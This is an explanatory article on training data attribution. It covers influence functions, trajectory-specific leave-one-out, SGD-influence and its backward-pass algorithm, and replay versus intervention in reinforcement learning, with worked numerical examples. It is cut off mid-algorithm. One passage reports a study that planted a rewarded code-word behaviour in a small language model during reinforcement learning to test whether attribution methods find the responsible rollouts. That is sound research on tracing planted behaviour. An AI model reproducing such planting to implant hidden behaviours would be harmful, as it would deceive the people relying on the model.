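# SGD-Influence and Data Value Embedding: attributing model behaviour to training data along a single training run

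## What training data attribution asks, and the tools it uses

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning research that studies which training examples made a model behave in a particular way. Researchers usually define this counterfactually, saying that an example mattered if the model would have behaved differently without it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, data curation and payment to data rights holders among the uses of attribution.

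SGD-influence and Data Value Embedding attribute a model's behaviour to its training data for one particular training run. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced SGD-influence. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) later reduced the computation enough for language models by storing one vector for each training example. Both methods follow an example's effect through every later update, whereas the influence function, an older tool, uses only the finished model.

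*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an example of attribution using hospital data. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Before training, they removed the records of 20 children who had not returned, leaving four children in the data, three of whom had returned. The classifier then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Its weights did not make the cause clear, since 14 of the 127 input features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then scored every training patient for influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, and found that the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

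### How a training run works

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which can be written as a single vector $\theta$. For an example $z$, the loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how wrong the model's output is. In a language model, the loss is high where the model gave a low probability to the actual next word. Training searches for parameters that make the loss small across the training set.

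With one parameter, the derivative from school calculus tells how fast the loss rises as the parameter grows. With $p$ parameters there are $p$ such derivatives, and the gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$ is the vector that holds them all. It points in the direction of steepest rise, so a small move the opposite way lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes such moves over and over. At step $t$ it takes a small batch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of examples $z_1, \dots, z_b$, adds up their gradients, and updates

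$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \big[\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_1) + \dots + \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_b)\big].$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the move and usually changes during training according to a schedule. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Hara and colleagues divide the sum by the batch size, but the formulas here use the plain sum, as Wang and colleagues do. If all batches are the same size, this choice only rescales the learning rate.

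The starting parameters, the order of the batches and the learning-rate schedule determine the sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, apart from small numerical noise in the hardware. This sequence is called the training run, or trajectory. A different random start or shuffle gives a different trajectory and a somewhat different final model. In a run of several epochs, the same example appears several times, and each appearance in a batch is called an occurrence.

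Under SGD, the update is a sum with a separate term for each example in the batch, so removing an example from one step means deleting its term. AdamW, the optimiser used to train most modern models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square. It moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second, and also shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that a change to one step's gradient stays in the running averages and so alters later updates directly, and that the division makes the update nonlinear in the gradient. A formula that treats removal as deleting one term therefore misdescribes AdamW.

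### Approximating a small change

Attribution methods avoid retraining by estimating what a small change would do. Their main device is the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent line. Near $x = 3$ the function $x^2$ is roughly $9 + 6(x - 3)$. At $x = 3.1$ this gives 9.6 where the true value is 9.61, and at $x = 4$ it gives 15 where the true value is 16. The estimate is good for small moves and gets worse as they grow. For a function of many parameters and a small shift $\Delta$ the same idea reads

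$$f(\theta + \Delta) \approx f(\theta) + \nabla f(\theta)^\top \Delta,$$

where the last term is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up.

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves, so $\nabla f(\theta + \Delta) \approx \nabla f(\theta) + H\Delta$. The eigenvalues of $H$ describe the shape of the loss around a point. The loss curves upward in directions with positive eigenvalues, curves downward in directions with negative ones, and does not curve in directions where the eigenvalue is zero.

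For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries. Wang and colleagues ran experiments on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. Its Hessian has about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ entries, far too many to store. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without writing out the matrix, using roughly as much computation as a gradient requires. Attribution methods differ largely in how they work without the full matrix.

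### Leave-one-out and the influence function

Ordinary leave-one-out is the direct experiment. Train a model on all $n$ examples and call the result $\hat\theta$; train again without example $z$ and call that result $\hat\theta_{-z}$. Then compare the two on a query $q$, the input whose loss or output one wants to explain:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z; q) = \ell(\hat\theta_{-z}, q) - \ell(\hat\theta, q).$$

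A positive value means the loss rises without $z$, so $z$ helped. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call such examples proponents and call examples that raised the loss opponents. The drawback is that computing these values requires one full retraining for every training example.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s used them to study outliers in regression. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning as an estimate of leave-one-out that needs no retraining. The derivation is short. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the training set, let $H$ be its Hessian at $\hat\theta$, and give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new best parameters $\hat\theta + \Delta$ sit where the slope of the reweighted loss is zero:

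$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta + \Delta, z).$$

Apply the Taylor approximation and drop the term that multiplies the two small quantities $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$:

$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z).$$

Here the derivation needs a minimum. If training has truly reached one, then $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, the first term vanishes, and $\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z)$. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. A dot product with the query's gradient turns the shift in parameters into a shift in the query's loss:

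$$\ell(\hat\theta_{-z}, q) - \ell(\hat\theta, q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z).$$

Koh and Liang give the effect of adding weight to $z$, so their formula has the opposite sign and no $1/n$. In either form, an example scores high when its gradient, multiplied by $H^{-1}$, aligns with the query's gradient. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which changing the parameters raises the loss on the rest of the training set only slightly.

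The formula can be checked by hand for a model with one parameter and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The minimum is the mean $m$ of the $n$ training values and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing $z$ moves the parameter by $(m - z)/n$. The true shift is $(m - z)/(n - 1)$, so with a hundred examples the estimate is one per cent too small. Koh and Liang found similarly close agreement for logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

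### Why the assumptions fail for neural networks

Linear models of this kind have a convex loss with a single lowest point. The derivation requires strict convexity because it makes every eigenvalue of $H$ positive, so $H^{-1}$ exists, and makes the minimum unique, so "the model trained without $z$" refers to one set of parameters close to $\hat\theta$. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the one a run approaches depends on where it started and the path it took. The Hessian of this loss often has zero or negative eigenvalues.

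The assumption of convergence also fails, because developers stop training early to save computing time or avoid overfitting. $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is then not zero, so the solution for $\Delta$ has an extra term, $-H^{-1}\nabla R(\hat\theta)$. This term describes how the parameters would move if training continued towards a minimum, and it is the same for every example $z$.

The standard fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$ so that all its eigenvalues are positive. This makes the inverse computable, but it also changes the quantity being estimated, because it penalises solutions far from the current parameters. There is no obvious right value for $\lambda$, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that too small a value makes the estimates markedly worse.

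Researchers usually test how much this matters by comparing the order of the estimated scores with the order of the true effects. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks follow a straight line, from 1 for identical order through 0 for no relation to −1 for reversed order. Kendall's tau has the same range and is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

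Early results looked encouraging. Koh and Liang trained a convolutional image classifier with only 2,616 parameters, which had not converged and whose Hessian was not positive definite. With damping, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. The test was easy, though, because it covered only the 100 examples with the highest predicted influence, and retraining started from the already trained parameters instead of from scratch.

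Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed random examples and retrained from both starting points. For five networks trained on MNIST data, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining results ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 when retraining began from the original starting point, and from −0.51 to 0.58 when it began from the finished parameters. Each correlation was based on only 20 removals and could easily be off by 0.2, but those for the original starting point are no evidence of a usable ranking.

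Bae and colleagues then split the mismatch into five sources: the difference between restarting from scratch and from the finished model, the effect of the damping term, the failure to converge, the error of the linear approximation, and the error of the numerical solver. The first three dominated in the neural networks they tested. Influence functions instead approximated fairly well the effect of raising the loss on $z$ while keeping the model's other predictions and its parameters near their present values. Spearman correlations with this effect ranged from 0.52 to 0.99 for the same five networks. This makes influence functions useful for finding mislabelled data, but not for working out what the training run would have produced without the example.

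Even with a better solver, the influence function also cannot account for when an example appeared in training, because it uses only the final parameters, the query and the content of $z$. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are copies of the same text, then $\nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_a) = \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z_b)$, and every other factor in the formula is shared. The two scores must be equal, even if the model was trained on one copy in the first step and the other in the last. Wang and colleagues make this their main objection, because large language models are often trained on each document only once, in a fixed order.

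When SGD runs on the one-parameter example with one training example per batch and a learning rate of 0.1, each update is $\theta_{t+1} = 0.9\,\theta_t + 0.1\,z_t$. The last example enters the final parameter with weight 0.1. An identical example twenty steps earlier enters with weight $0.1 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.012, roughly an eighth as much. The order of the examples matters even though the loss is convex, because the run ends without settling at the minimum.

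### Following one run or comparing many

Even exact leave-one-out is an unreliable target for a neural network. Sindlinger and colleagues note that it is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining, since a new shuffle can change the model more than removing the example does. Some methods, including SGD-Influence and Data Value Embedding, hold this randomness fixed. They follow one training run, keep its starting parameters, batches and batch order, and estimate how the final model would differ if a single occurrence of an example had been absent. Other methods train many models on different subsets of the data and compare them, so that the randomness of individual runs can average out.

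Published classifications group the methods differently. Hammoudeh and Lowd separate retraining-based methods from gradient-based ones, and *Concept Influence* (2026) treats the same two groups as ends of a spectrum. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) counts following the training trajectory as one way of scaling up influence functions, while the 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues gives it its own category. The split between one run and many matters more than whether a method uses gradients when the question is which examples made this model answer this way. A developer with one finished model and its training log wants to know about that run, while an average over many runs is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy a dataset for future models.

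## The quantity estimated: one example removed from one step

SGD-influence and Data Value Embedding estimate trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO), the change in a query's loss when one occurrence of a training example is removed and the rest of the run proceeds as before.

### The original run and the altered run

Suppose a run used example $z^*$ in the batch of step $s$. Until then the altered run is the same as the original, so both reach step $s$ with the parameters $\theta_s$. Write $G_t(\theta)$ for the sum of the gradients of all the examples in batch $\mathcal{B}_t$, computed at the parameters $\theta$. At step $s$ the altered run leaves the gradient of $z^*$ out of this sum:

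$$\theta'_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta_s \big[ G_s(\theta_s) - \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*) \big].$$

Every later step uses its full batch again:

$$\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta_t \, G_t(\theta'_t), \qquad t = s+1, \dots, T-1.$$

The starting parameters, the order of the batches, the contents of all later batches and the learning-rate schedule are the same in both runs. The later gradients differ, because the altered run computes them at $\theta'_t$ instead of $\theta_t$. Just after the removal, the two sets of parameters are exactly $\eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*)$ apart. Each later update can then shrink this gap, widen it or turn it in another direction. Wang and colleagues define TSLOO by the loss at the end:

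$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z^*; q) = \ell(\theta'_T, q) - \ell(\theta_T, q).$$

A positive value means that the example helped, as with ordinary leave-one-out. However, Wang and colleagues define ordinary leave-one-out with the opposite sign, as the full model's loss minus the loss after removal, so in their paper a helpful example has a negative leave-one-out value but a positive TSLOO.

No other example replaces $z^*$, and the others in its batch keep their weight. Hara and colleagues average gradients over the batch, so they still divide by the original batch size after the removal. Dividing by the smaller number would give each remaining example more weight, and the comparison would then mix the effect of removing $z^*$ with the effect of reweighting the others.

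TSLOO is defined for each occurrence of an example, so an example that appears in five epochs has five values. A different shuffle would change these values. Averaging the example's effect over shuffles and random initializations gives a separate quantity, the expected leave-one-out. Measuring TSLOO directly means rerunning training from step $s$ to the end for each occurrence. A run of $T$ steps with $b$ examples per batch has $Tb$ occurrences, and each rerun takes about half as long as the full run on average. Hardware also adds some numerical noise to the reruns, which Deng and colleagues found was small compared with the total error of the estimates they tested.

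### A run of three steps

A model with one parameter can show how an example's position in the run matters. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\theta})$, and training starts at $\theta_0 = 0$ with a learning rate of 1. Each step uses one example, first A with $y = +1$, then C with $y = -1$, then B, which is identical to A. Each update moves $\theta$ towards the example's label by $1/(1 + e^{y\theta})$, which is larger when the model is more wrong. The query has the label $+1$, like A and B.

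| Run | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\theta_3$ | Query loss | TSLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three examples | 0.500 | −0.122 | 0.408 | 0.510 | |
| Without A | 0.000 | −0.500 | 0.122 | 0.634 | 0.124 |
| Without C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.348 | −0.162 |
| Without B | 0.500 | −0.122 | −0.122 | 0.756 | 0.246 |

A and B helped, and C, which has the opposite label, did harm. B's value is about twice A's, even though the two examples are identical. Their updates were similar in size, 0.500 for A and 0.531 for B, so most of the difference comes from the later steps. Without A, the parameter is 0.500 lower after the first step. C then pushes it down by 0.500 instead of 0.622, which narrows the gap between the runs with and without A to 0.378. B pushes it up by 0.622 instead of 0.531, which narrows the gap to 0.286. B comes last, so no later step reduces the effect of removing it.

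The influence function assigns A and B the same value. At the final parameter, A, B and the query all have the gradient −0.3994, and the average Hessian over the three training examples is 0.2399, so the formula gives $0.3994^2 / (3 \times 0.2399) = 0.222$ for both. As in the earlier one-parameter example, order matters even though the loss is convex, because the run stops at 0.408, short of the minimum at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

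The run also shows that one example's value depends on the others. If training had ended before B, the gap left by removing A would have been 0.378 instead of 0.286. One reason Wang and colleagues give for using TSLOO is that a later example can strengthen or weaken the effect of a related earlier one.

### Three meanings of "SGD-influence"

The literature uses the name SGD-influence for three different things. Hara and colleagues, who coined it, compared the original training run with one that starts from the same parameters but leaves the example out of every step in which it would have appeared. They defined the SGD-influence at any step $t$ of training as the exact difference between the two runs, the altered parameters minus the original ones, which is a vector with one entry per parameter.

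Hara and colleagues estimate the change in loss by taking the dot product of this vector with the query's gradient, as the influence function does. The result has the same sign as TSLOO. Using the gradient of the model's output instead gives the approximate change in the output. For A in the three-step run, the parameter difference is −0.286 and the query's gradient is −0.399, so the estimate is 0.114. The true change in loss was 0.124. The estimate is off even though the parameter difference is exact, because the dot product is a linear approximation of the change in loss.

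Wang and colleagues credit their definition to Hara and colleagues, but it removes one occurrence of an example instead of all of them, and it measures the loss instead of the parameters. In a run of one epoch the first difference disappears, since each example occurs once. Over several epochs it can be large. Suppose A and B were two appearances of the same training example. Removing both leaves only C, the run ends at −0.500, and the query's loss rises by 0.46. The two TSLOO values add up to only 0.37, because when one appearance is missing the other partly makes up for it. A sum of TSLOO values over epochs can thus understate the effect of deleting the example from the dataset.

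The second meaning is a first-order estimate of the exact loss change. Deng and colleagues call the exact change TSLOO and the estimate "SGD-influence". They then narrow the name to the efficient version by Wang and colleagues, which replaces each batch's Hessian with products of gradients. Their accuracy figures for "SGD-influence" use this third meaning, so they include the error from that replacement. Here, SGD-influence means the first-order estimate with the Hessian left in place, and TSLOO means the exact change.

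### When a removal changes the later data

TSLOO keeps the later batches fixed, which makes sense when the data existed before training began. In online reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data. It makes several attempts at a task, called rollouts, receives a reward for each, updates its parameters and then tries again. Removing one rollout would change the model and therefore its later rollouts, but TSLOO holds those fixed. The same problem arises in a supervised run that uses the current model to choose its next batch.

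Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to continue training after an example is removed. Replay trains the altered learner on the data recorded in the original run. Intervention keeps the recorded data only up to the removal, then lets the altered learner collect new data. Rege classifies the definitions used by Hara and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues as replay, and proves that replay and intervention agree on average when later data do not depend on the learner. Pretraining a language model on a fixed sequence of documents meets that condition.

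If the condition fails, even a complete set of replays may not reveal the effect of an intervention. Rege's proof uses a learner whose state is a single number. The state after the first observation is 0, or −1 if the learner ignores that observation. The second observation is 1 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta$ is the state and $\gamma$ is a property of the environment. The final state equals the second observation.

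Ignoring the first observation changes nothing for any $\gamma$ if the second stays as recorded, but if the environment redraws the second, the effect depends on $\gamma$. The expected final state falls from 0.5 to 0.12 for $\gamma = 2$ and rises to 0.88 for $\gamma = -2$. We cannot distinguish these environments from the original run alone, because at state 0 the second observation is 1 with probability 0.5 in all of them.

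Replay can also get the direction wrong. Rege shows this with a two-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, and sees a reward only for the one it chose. The learner's state is its probability of choosing arm 1. A reward moves the log-odds of that probability towards the chosen arm by the learning rate divided by that arm's probability when it was chosen, so a less likely choice causes a bigger move. The learner starts at 1/4, chooses arm 1, receives a reward and moves to 1/2.

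If that first reward gets slightly more weight and the second choice stays as recorded, a reward for arm 1 raises the probability of arm 1 by less than before, and a reward for arm 0 lowers it by more. When the second learning rate is above 1 and the arms nearly always give a reward, this more than cancels the initial increase, so the final probability of arm 1 falls on average. If the learner chooses again instead, it chooses arm 1 more often and collects more rewards from it, so the final probability rises. Rege informally explains the reversal by saying that an unrewarded choice corrects the learner. That explanation does not fit this update rule, because a reward of zero leaves the learner unchanged, but the proof does not rely on it.

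Such a large learning rate is unusual. Rege shows that when the learning rate is small and no choice becomes nearly certain, the gap between replay and intervention is at most a multiple of the squared learning rate. The effect of a single observation shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, so replay becomes relatively more accurate as the steps get smaller. But the bound also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so it is weaker for long runs.

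One can sometimes recover the intervention from recorded data by reweighting each continuation according to how much more or less likely the altered learner is to produce it than the original. This requires that the learner affect later data only through its choices, that the probabilities of those choices be known, and that the altered learner do nothing the original could never have done. Rege shows that the method fails if the learner also affects, in some unspecified way, which situations or rewards come up.

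Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define a leave-one-out quantity for reinforcement learning. They remove one occurrence of a rollout record and let the altered model collect its own later data. Their estimator, also called RL-IF, has one term for the effect on later updates and another for the effect on later data. Without the second term, it estimates the effect of the removal with later data held fixed.

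They tested both versions on FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation task, over two rounds of training, using 256 retraining runs to measure the actual effects of removal. The full estimator had a correlation of 0.687 with the measured effects, against 0.461 without the data term. TracIn, a simpler method that multiplies an example's gradient by the query's without following the later updates, reached 0.538. The evidence for this order is thin. The standard errors were 0.041 for the full estimator and about 0.16 for the other two, so the full estimator's lead over TracIn is smaller than TracIn's standard error.

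On two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the data term made almost no difference. Removing a single record had too small an effect to measure, so Liu and colleagues retrained 32 times without each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 records. They then computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation, across subsets, between a subset's summed attribution scores and the measured effect of removing it. The full estimator scored 0.192 on Ant and 0.218 on HalfCheetah, and without the data term it scored 0.191 and 0.218. FrozenLake had a learning rate 50 times higher and a much flatter loss, which may explain why the data term mattered more there. Ignoring changes in later data seems harmless in some runs, but with scores near 0.2, neither version predicted the effects well.

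A high score in this setting can also come from something other than tracing the behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B so that the responsible rollouts were known. After a short supervised warm-up, the model received a bonus for some responses containing a made-up code word during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps. Retraining in a closely matched earlier set-up confirmed that the rewarded responses were the cause. Removing them made the model give the code word 15 to 35 percentage points less often on test prompts, while removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

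Nautiyal then tested how well several gradient-based estimators could find the rewarded responses, measuring the share of their top picks that were correct. Chance was about 0.09. The best estimator in each of three runs scored 0.404, 0.392 and 0.421. A control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradient, with no information about the behaviour, scored 0.422, 0.396 and 0.385, beating the best estimator in the first two runs. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt and provides no learning signal when all their rewards are equal. The bonus made the rewards unequal and the gradients larger, so the control could find the affected steps from gradient size alone.

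Within the steps that produced learning, every method scored close to chance. This was partly unavoidable, because the test stored one gradient per step and gave all the responses in a step the same score. Results with a separate gradient for each response were inconclusive. After a correction for how fluent the responses were, one estimator scored 0.624 at separating responses with the code word from those without it, where 0.5 is chance. On a fresh sample of responses from the same saved model, it scored 0.526.

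Nautiyal tested neither SGD-influence nor Data Value Embedding, and used only one small model and one planted word. But the gradient-size control is a sensible check for both methods, because removing an example from step $s$ shifts the parameters at that step by the learning rate times the example's gradient. An example with a large gradient can therefore get a large score for almost any query.

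## SGD-influence: carrying a removal to the end of training

SGD-influence estimates TSLOO from the original run, without retraining. The calculation lowers the weight of one occurrence of an example by a tiny amount, follows the effect through every later update, and scales the result up to a full removal.

### Deriving the estimate

Wang and colleagues begin by giving the occurrence of $z^*$ at step $s$ the weight $1 - \varepsilon$. Let $\theta_t(\varepsilon)$ be the parameters that the run reaches at step $t$ with this weight. Nothing before step $s$ depends on $\varepsilon$, and at step $s$ the update is

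$$\theta_{s+1}(\varepsilon) = \theta_s - \eta_s \big[ G_s(\theta_s) - \varepsilon \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*) \big].$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original run and setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives the altered run from the definition of TSLOO. Every later step uses its full batch:

$$\theta_{t+1}(\varepsilon) = \theta_t(\varepsilon) - \eta_t \, G_t(\theta_t(\varepsilon)).$$

Now let $d_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t(\varepsilon)$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that parameter moves as the weight starts to fall. Differentiating the update at step $s$ gives

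$$d_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*).$$

In the later updates, $\varepsilon$ affects the batch gradient $G_t$ only through the parameters. By the chain rule, the derivative of $G_t$ is therefore the batch's Hessian $H_t$, the sum of the Hessians of its examples at $\theta_t$, multiplied by $d_t$. This gives the recursion

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta_t H_t d_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, d_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Applying the recursion at every step from $s+1$ to the end yields

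$$d_T = \underbrace{(I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})}_{P_s} \; \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*).$$

The propagation product $P_s$ is a matrix product with one factor for each step after the removal, with the last step on the left. The order matters because the factors usually don't commute. If the example is in the final batch, no steps follow, so $P_s = I$.

Since $d_T$ is a rate of change per unit of $\varepsilon$, and full removal means going from 0 to 1, $d_T$ is also the first-order estimate of the change in the final parameters. A dot product with the query's gradient turns it into an estimated change in loss:

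$$\text{score} = \eta_s \, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)^\top P_s \, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*).$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the original run. The influence function has $\tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}$ in place of $\eta_s P_s$, and it uses the example's gradient at the final parameters instead of those at step $s$. With SGD-influence, two copies of the same text can receive different scores, because the model had different parameters when it trained on each copy and different batches followed.

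Hara and colleagues reached the same estimate by comparing the two runs directly. At each later step, the gap between the runs changes by $-\eta_t$ times the difference between their batch gradients, $G_t(\theta'_t) - G_t(\theta_t)$. Their estimate replaces this difference with $H_t(\theta'_t - \theta_t)$. The exact difference would use the Hessian averaged along the straight line between the two runs, but $H_t$ is the Hessian at one end of that line. For a quadratic loss, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so the estimated parameters are exact, as in the earlier one-parameter example, where every factor was 0.9.

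### Two sources of error in the three-step run

In the run that trained on A, C and B in turn, each matrix is a single number. The second derivative of the loss was 0.235 when the model trained on C and 0.249 when it trained on B. With a learning rate of 1, the factors are 0.765 and 0.751. The gradient of A was −0.5, so the estimated change in the final parameter from removing A is $0.751 \times 0.765 \times (-0.5) = -0.287$. Multiplying by the query's gradient of −0.399 gives a score of 0.115. The change from removing C is multiplied only by B's factor, and the change from removing B is multiplied by neither factor.

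| Example removed | Estimated parameter change | True parameter change | Score | TSLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.287 | −0.286 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| C | 0.467 | 0.469 | −0.187 | −0.162 |
| B | −0.531 | −0.531 | 0.212 | 0.246 |

A score differs from TSLOO because of two approximations. Propagation only approximates the parameter change, and the dot product with the query's gradient assumes that the query's loss is linear in the parameters. For A, using the true parameter change gave 0.114 instead of 0.115, so nearly all the error comes from the second approximation. For B, the parameter change is exact, so the linear approximation causes the whole gap between 0.212 and 0.246.

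The estimate of A's parameter change is so accurate partly by luck, because its errors at two steps offset each other. The gap between the two runs actually shrank by factors of 0.755 and 0.757, so the estimate was slightly too high at the first step and slightly too low at the second.

All three scores are too low because the query's loss is convex, so its tangent lies below it. A and B therefore look less helpful than they were, and C more harmful, though the ranking is still right. Adding the second-order term, half the query's second derivative times the square of the parameter change, would raise the scores of A and B to 0.125 and 0.246. In a large model, this correction would need a separate parameter change for every example, which the efficient algorithm of Hara and colleagues does not compute.

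The query's curvature matters this much here because removing one of three examples is a large change. In a small network trained on MNIST, Deng and colleagues found that propagation caused most of the error that remained after they matched their formula to the optimiser.

A tiny change can be scaled up to a full removal only if the effect grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls a training procedure smooth if small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative. It notes that many standard training procedures are not smooth, although one can often build a similar procedure that is. If a procedure is not smooth, even an exact derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$ can predict the effect of removal badly.

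### What each factor does to the effect of a removal

The eigenvalues of the Hessian determine whether a later step shrinks or enlarges the gap between the two runs. If the gap lies along an eigenvector of the batch's Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the step multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The table shows the result after 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant Hessian.

| Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Factor per step | Gap after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
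|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | about $10^{-30}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 25 | −1.5 | about $4 \times 10^{17}$ |

In directions where curvature is high, the loss rises steeply on both sides of a low point. Later batches pull both runs back towards that point, so the effect of the removal soon disappears. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe this as training forgetting earlier parameter values in those directions. Where curvature is low, later batches hardly constrain the parameters, so the gap between the runs persists and an early example can have a lasting effect.

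Negative curvature drives the runs apart, much as two balls released on opposite sides of a ridge roll away from each other. The gap in the last row grows for a different reason. When $\lambda$ exceeds 20, which is twice the reciprocal of the learning rate, each update overshoots the minimum and leaves the parameter farther from it than before, so the gap changes sign at every step and grows. When $\lambda$ is between 10 and 20, the gap also changes sign at every step, but it shrinks.

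In a real network, the Hessian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors change from batch to batch, so one batch may remove a gap that the previous batch left unchanged. We can only find how the full product behaves by multiplying the matrices for each step along the actual run.

Even slight growth per step becomes unmanageable over a long run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters on web text and arithmetic problems, then traced the loss on held-out problems back through training. It used MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, which computes the same kind of derivative through whatever optimiser the run used. The vector carried backward grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and after 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. At 0.5% per step, a value that starts at 1 exceeds the largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic after about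 17,800 steps.

Limiting the size of the vector kept all the scores finite but did not make them useful. In two runs, Lee and colleagues removed 12 subsets of the data and retrained, and found linear datamodeling scores of 0.217 and 0.168. With so few subsets, neither differs reliably from zero. The method did much better over short stretches of training. In a larger model with 152 million parameters, the median score was at least 0.86 in each of four 100-step windows. These scores measure only how data within a window affected the loss at its end, so they don't show how early data affected the finished model.

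The influence function also emerges from these factors, under restrictive conditions. In the one-parameter example with factors of 0.9, an occurrence at the last step has weight 0.1, one at the step before has weight 0.09, then 0.081, and so on. These weights add up to 1, the inverse of the Hessian. The matrix version is

$$\eta I + \eta (I - \eta H) + \eta (I - \eta H)^2 + \dots = H^{-1},$$

which holds when $H$ stays fixed, all its eigenvalues are positive and the learning rate is small enough for training to be stable. If an example recurs at random positions throughout a long run of this kind, its expected total effect approaches the influence function. Bae, Lin and colleagues derive this connection as part of a method that uses only a few saved checkpoints.

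In an appendix, Hara and colleagues connect SGD-influence to the influence function in a different way. They consider solving for the influence function's $H^{-1} \nabla \ell$ by SGD, and write the result as a product of factors like $P_s$ plus a remainder proportional to the learning rate. They treat the remainder as negligible, which works only if the solve takes few steps. Each step adds another term to the remainder, and over many steps those terms sum to $H^{-1} \nabla \ell$ while the product shrinks to zero. One occurrence's SGD-influence therefore resembles a single term of that sum, while the influence function resembles the whole sum.

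### One backward pass for every example

Multiplying out $P_s$ separately for every example would be far too slow. Hara and colleagues avoid this by starting from the query. Because every Hessian is symmetric, the score can be regrouped as

$$\text{score} = \eta_s \, u_s^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*), \qquad u_s = (I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q).$$

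The vector $u_s$ depends on the query and on the steps after $s$, but not on $z^*$, so all the examples in a batch share it. Computing the vector for the previous step takes one more multiplication.

Their method has two algorithms. The first runs during training and saves three things at each step: which examples are in the batch, the learning rate, and the parameters before the update. The second runs after training. It sets $u$ to the query's gradient at the final parameters, sets every example's score to zero, and then goes through the saved steps from last to first:

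1. Load the batch, the learning rate $\eta_t$ and the parameters $\theta_t$.
2. For each example $z$ in the batch, add $\eta_t \, u^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ to its score.
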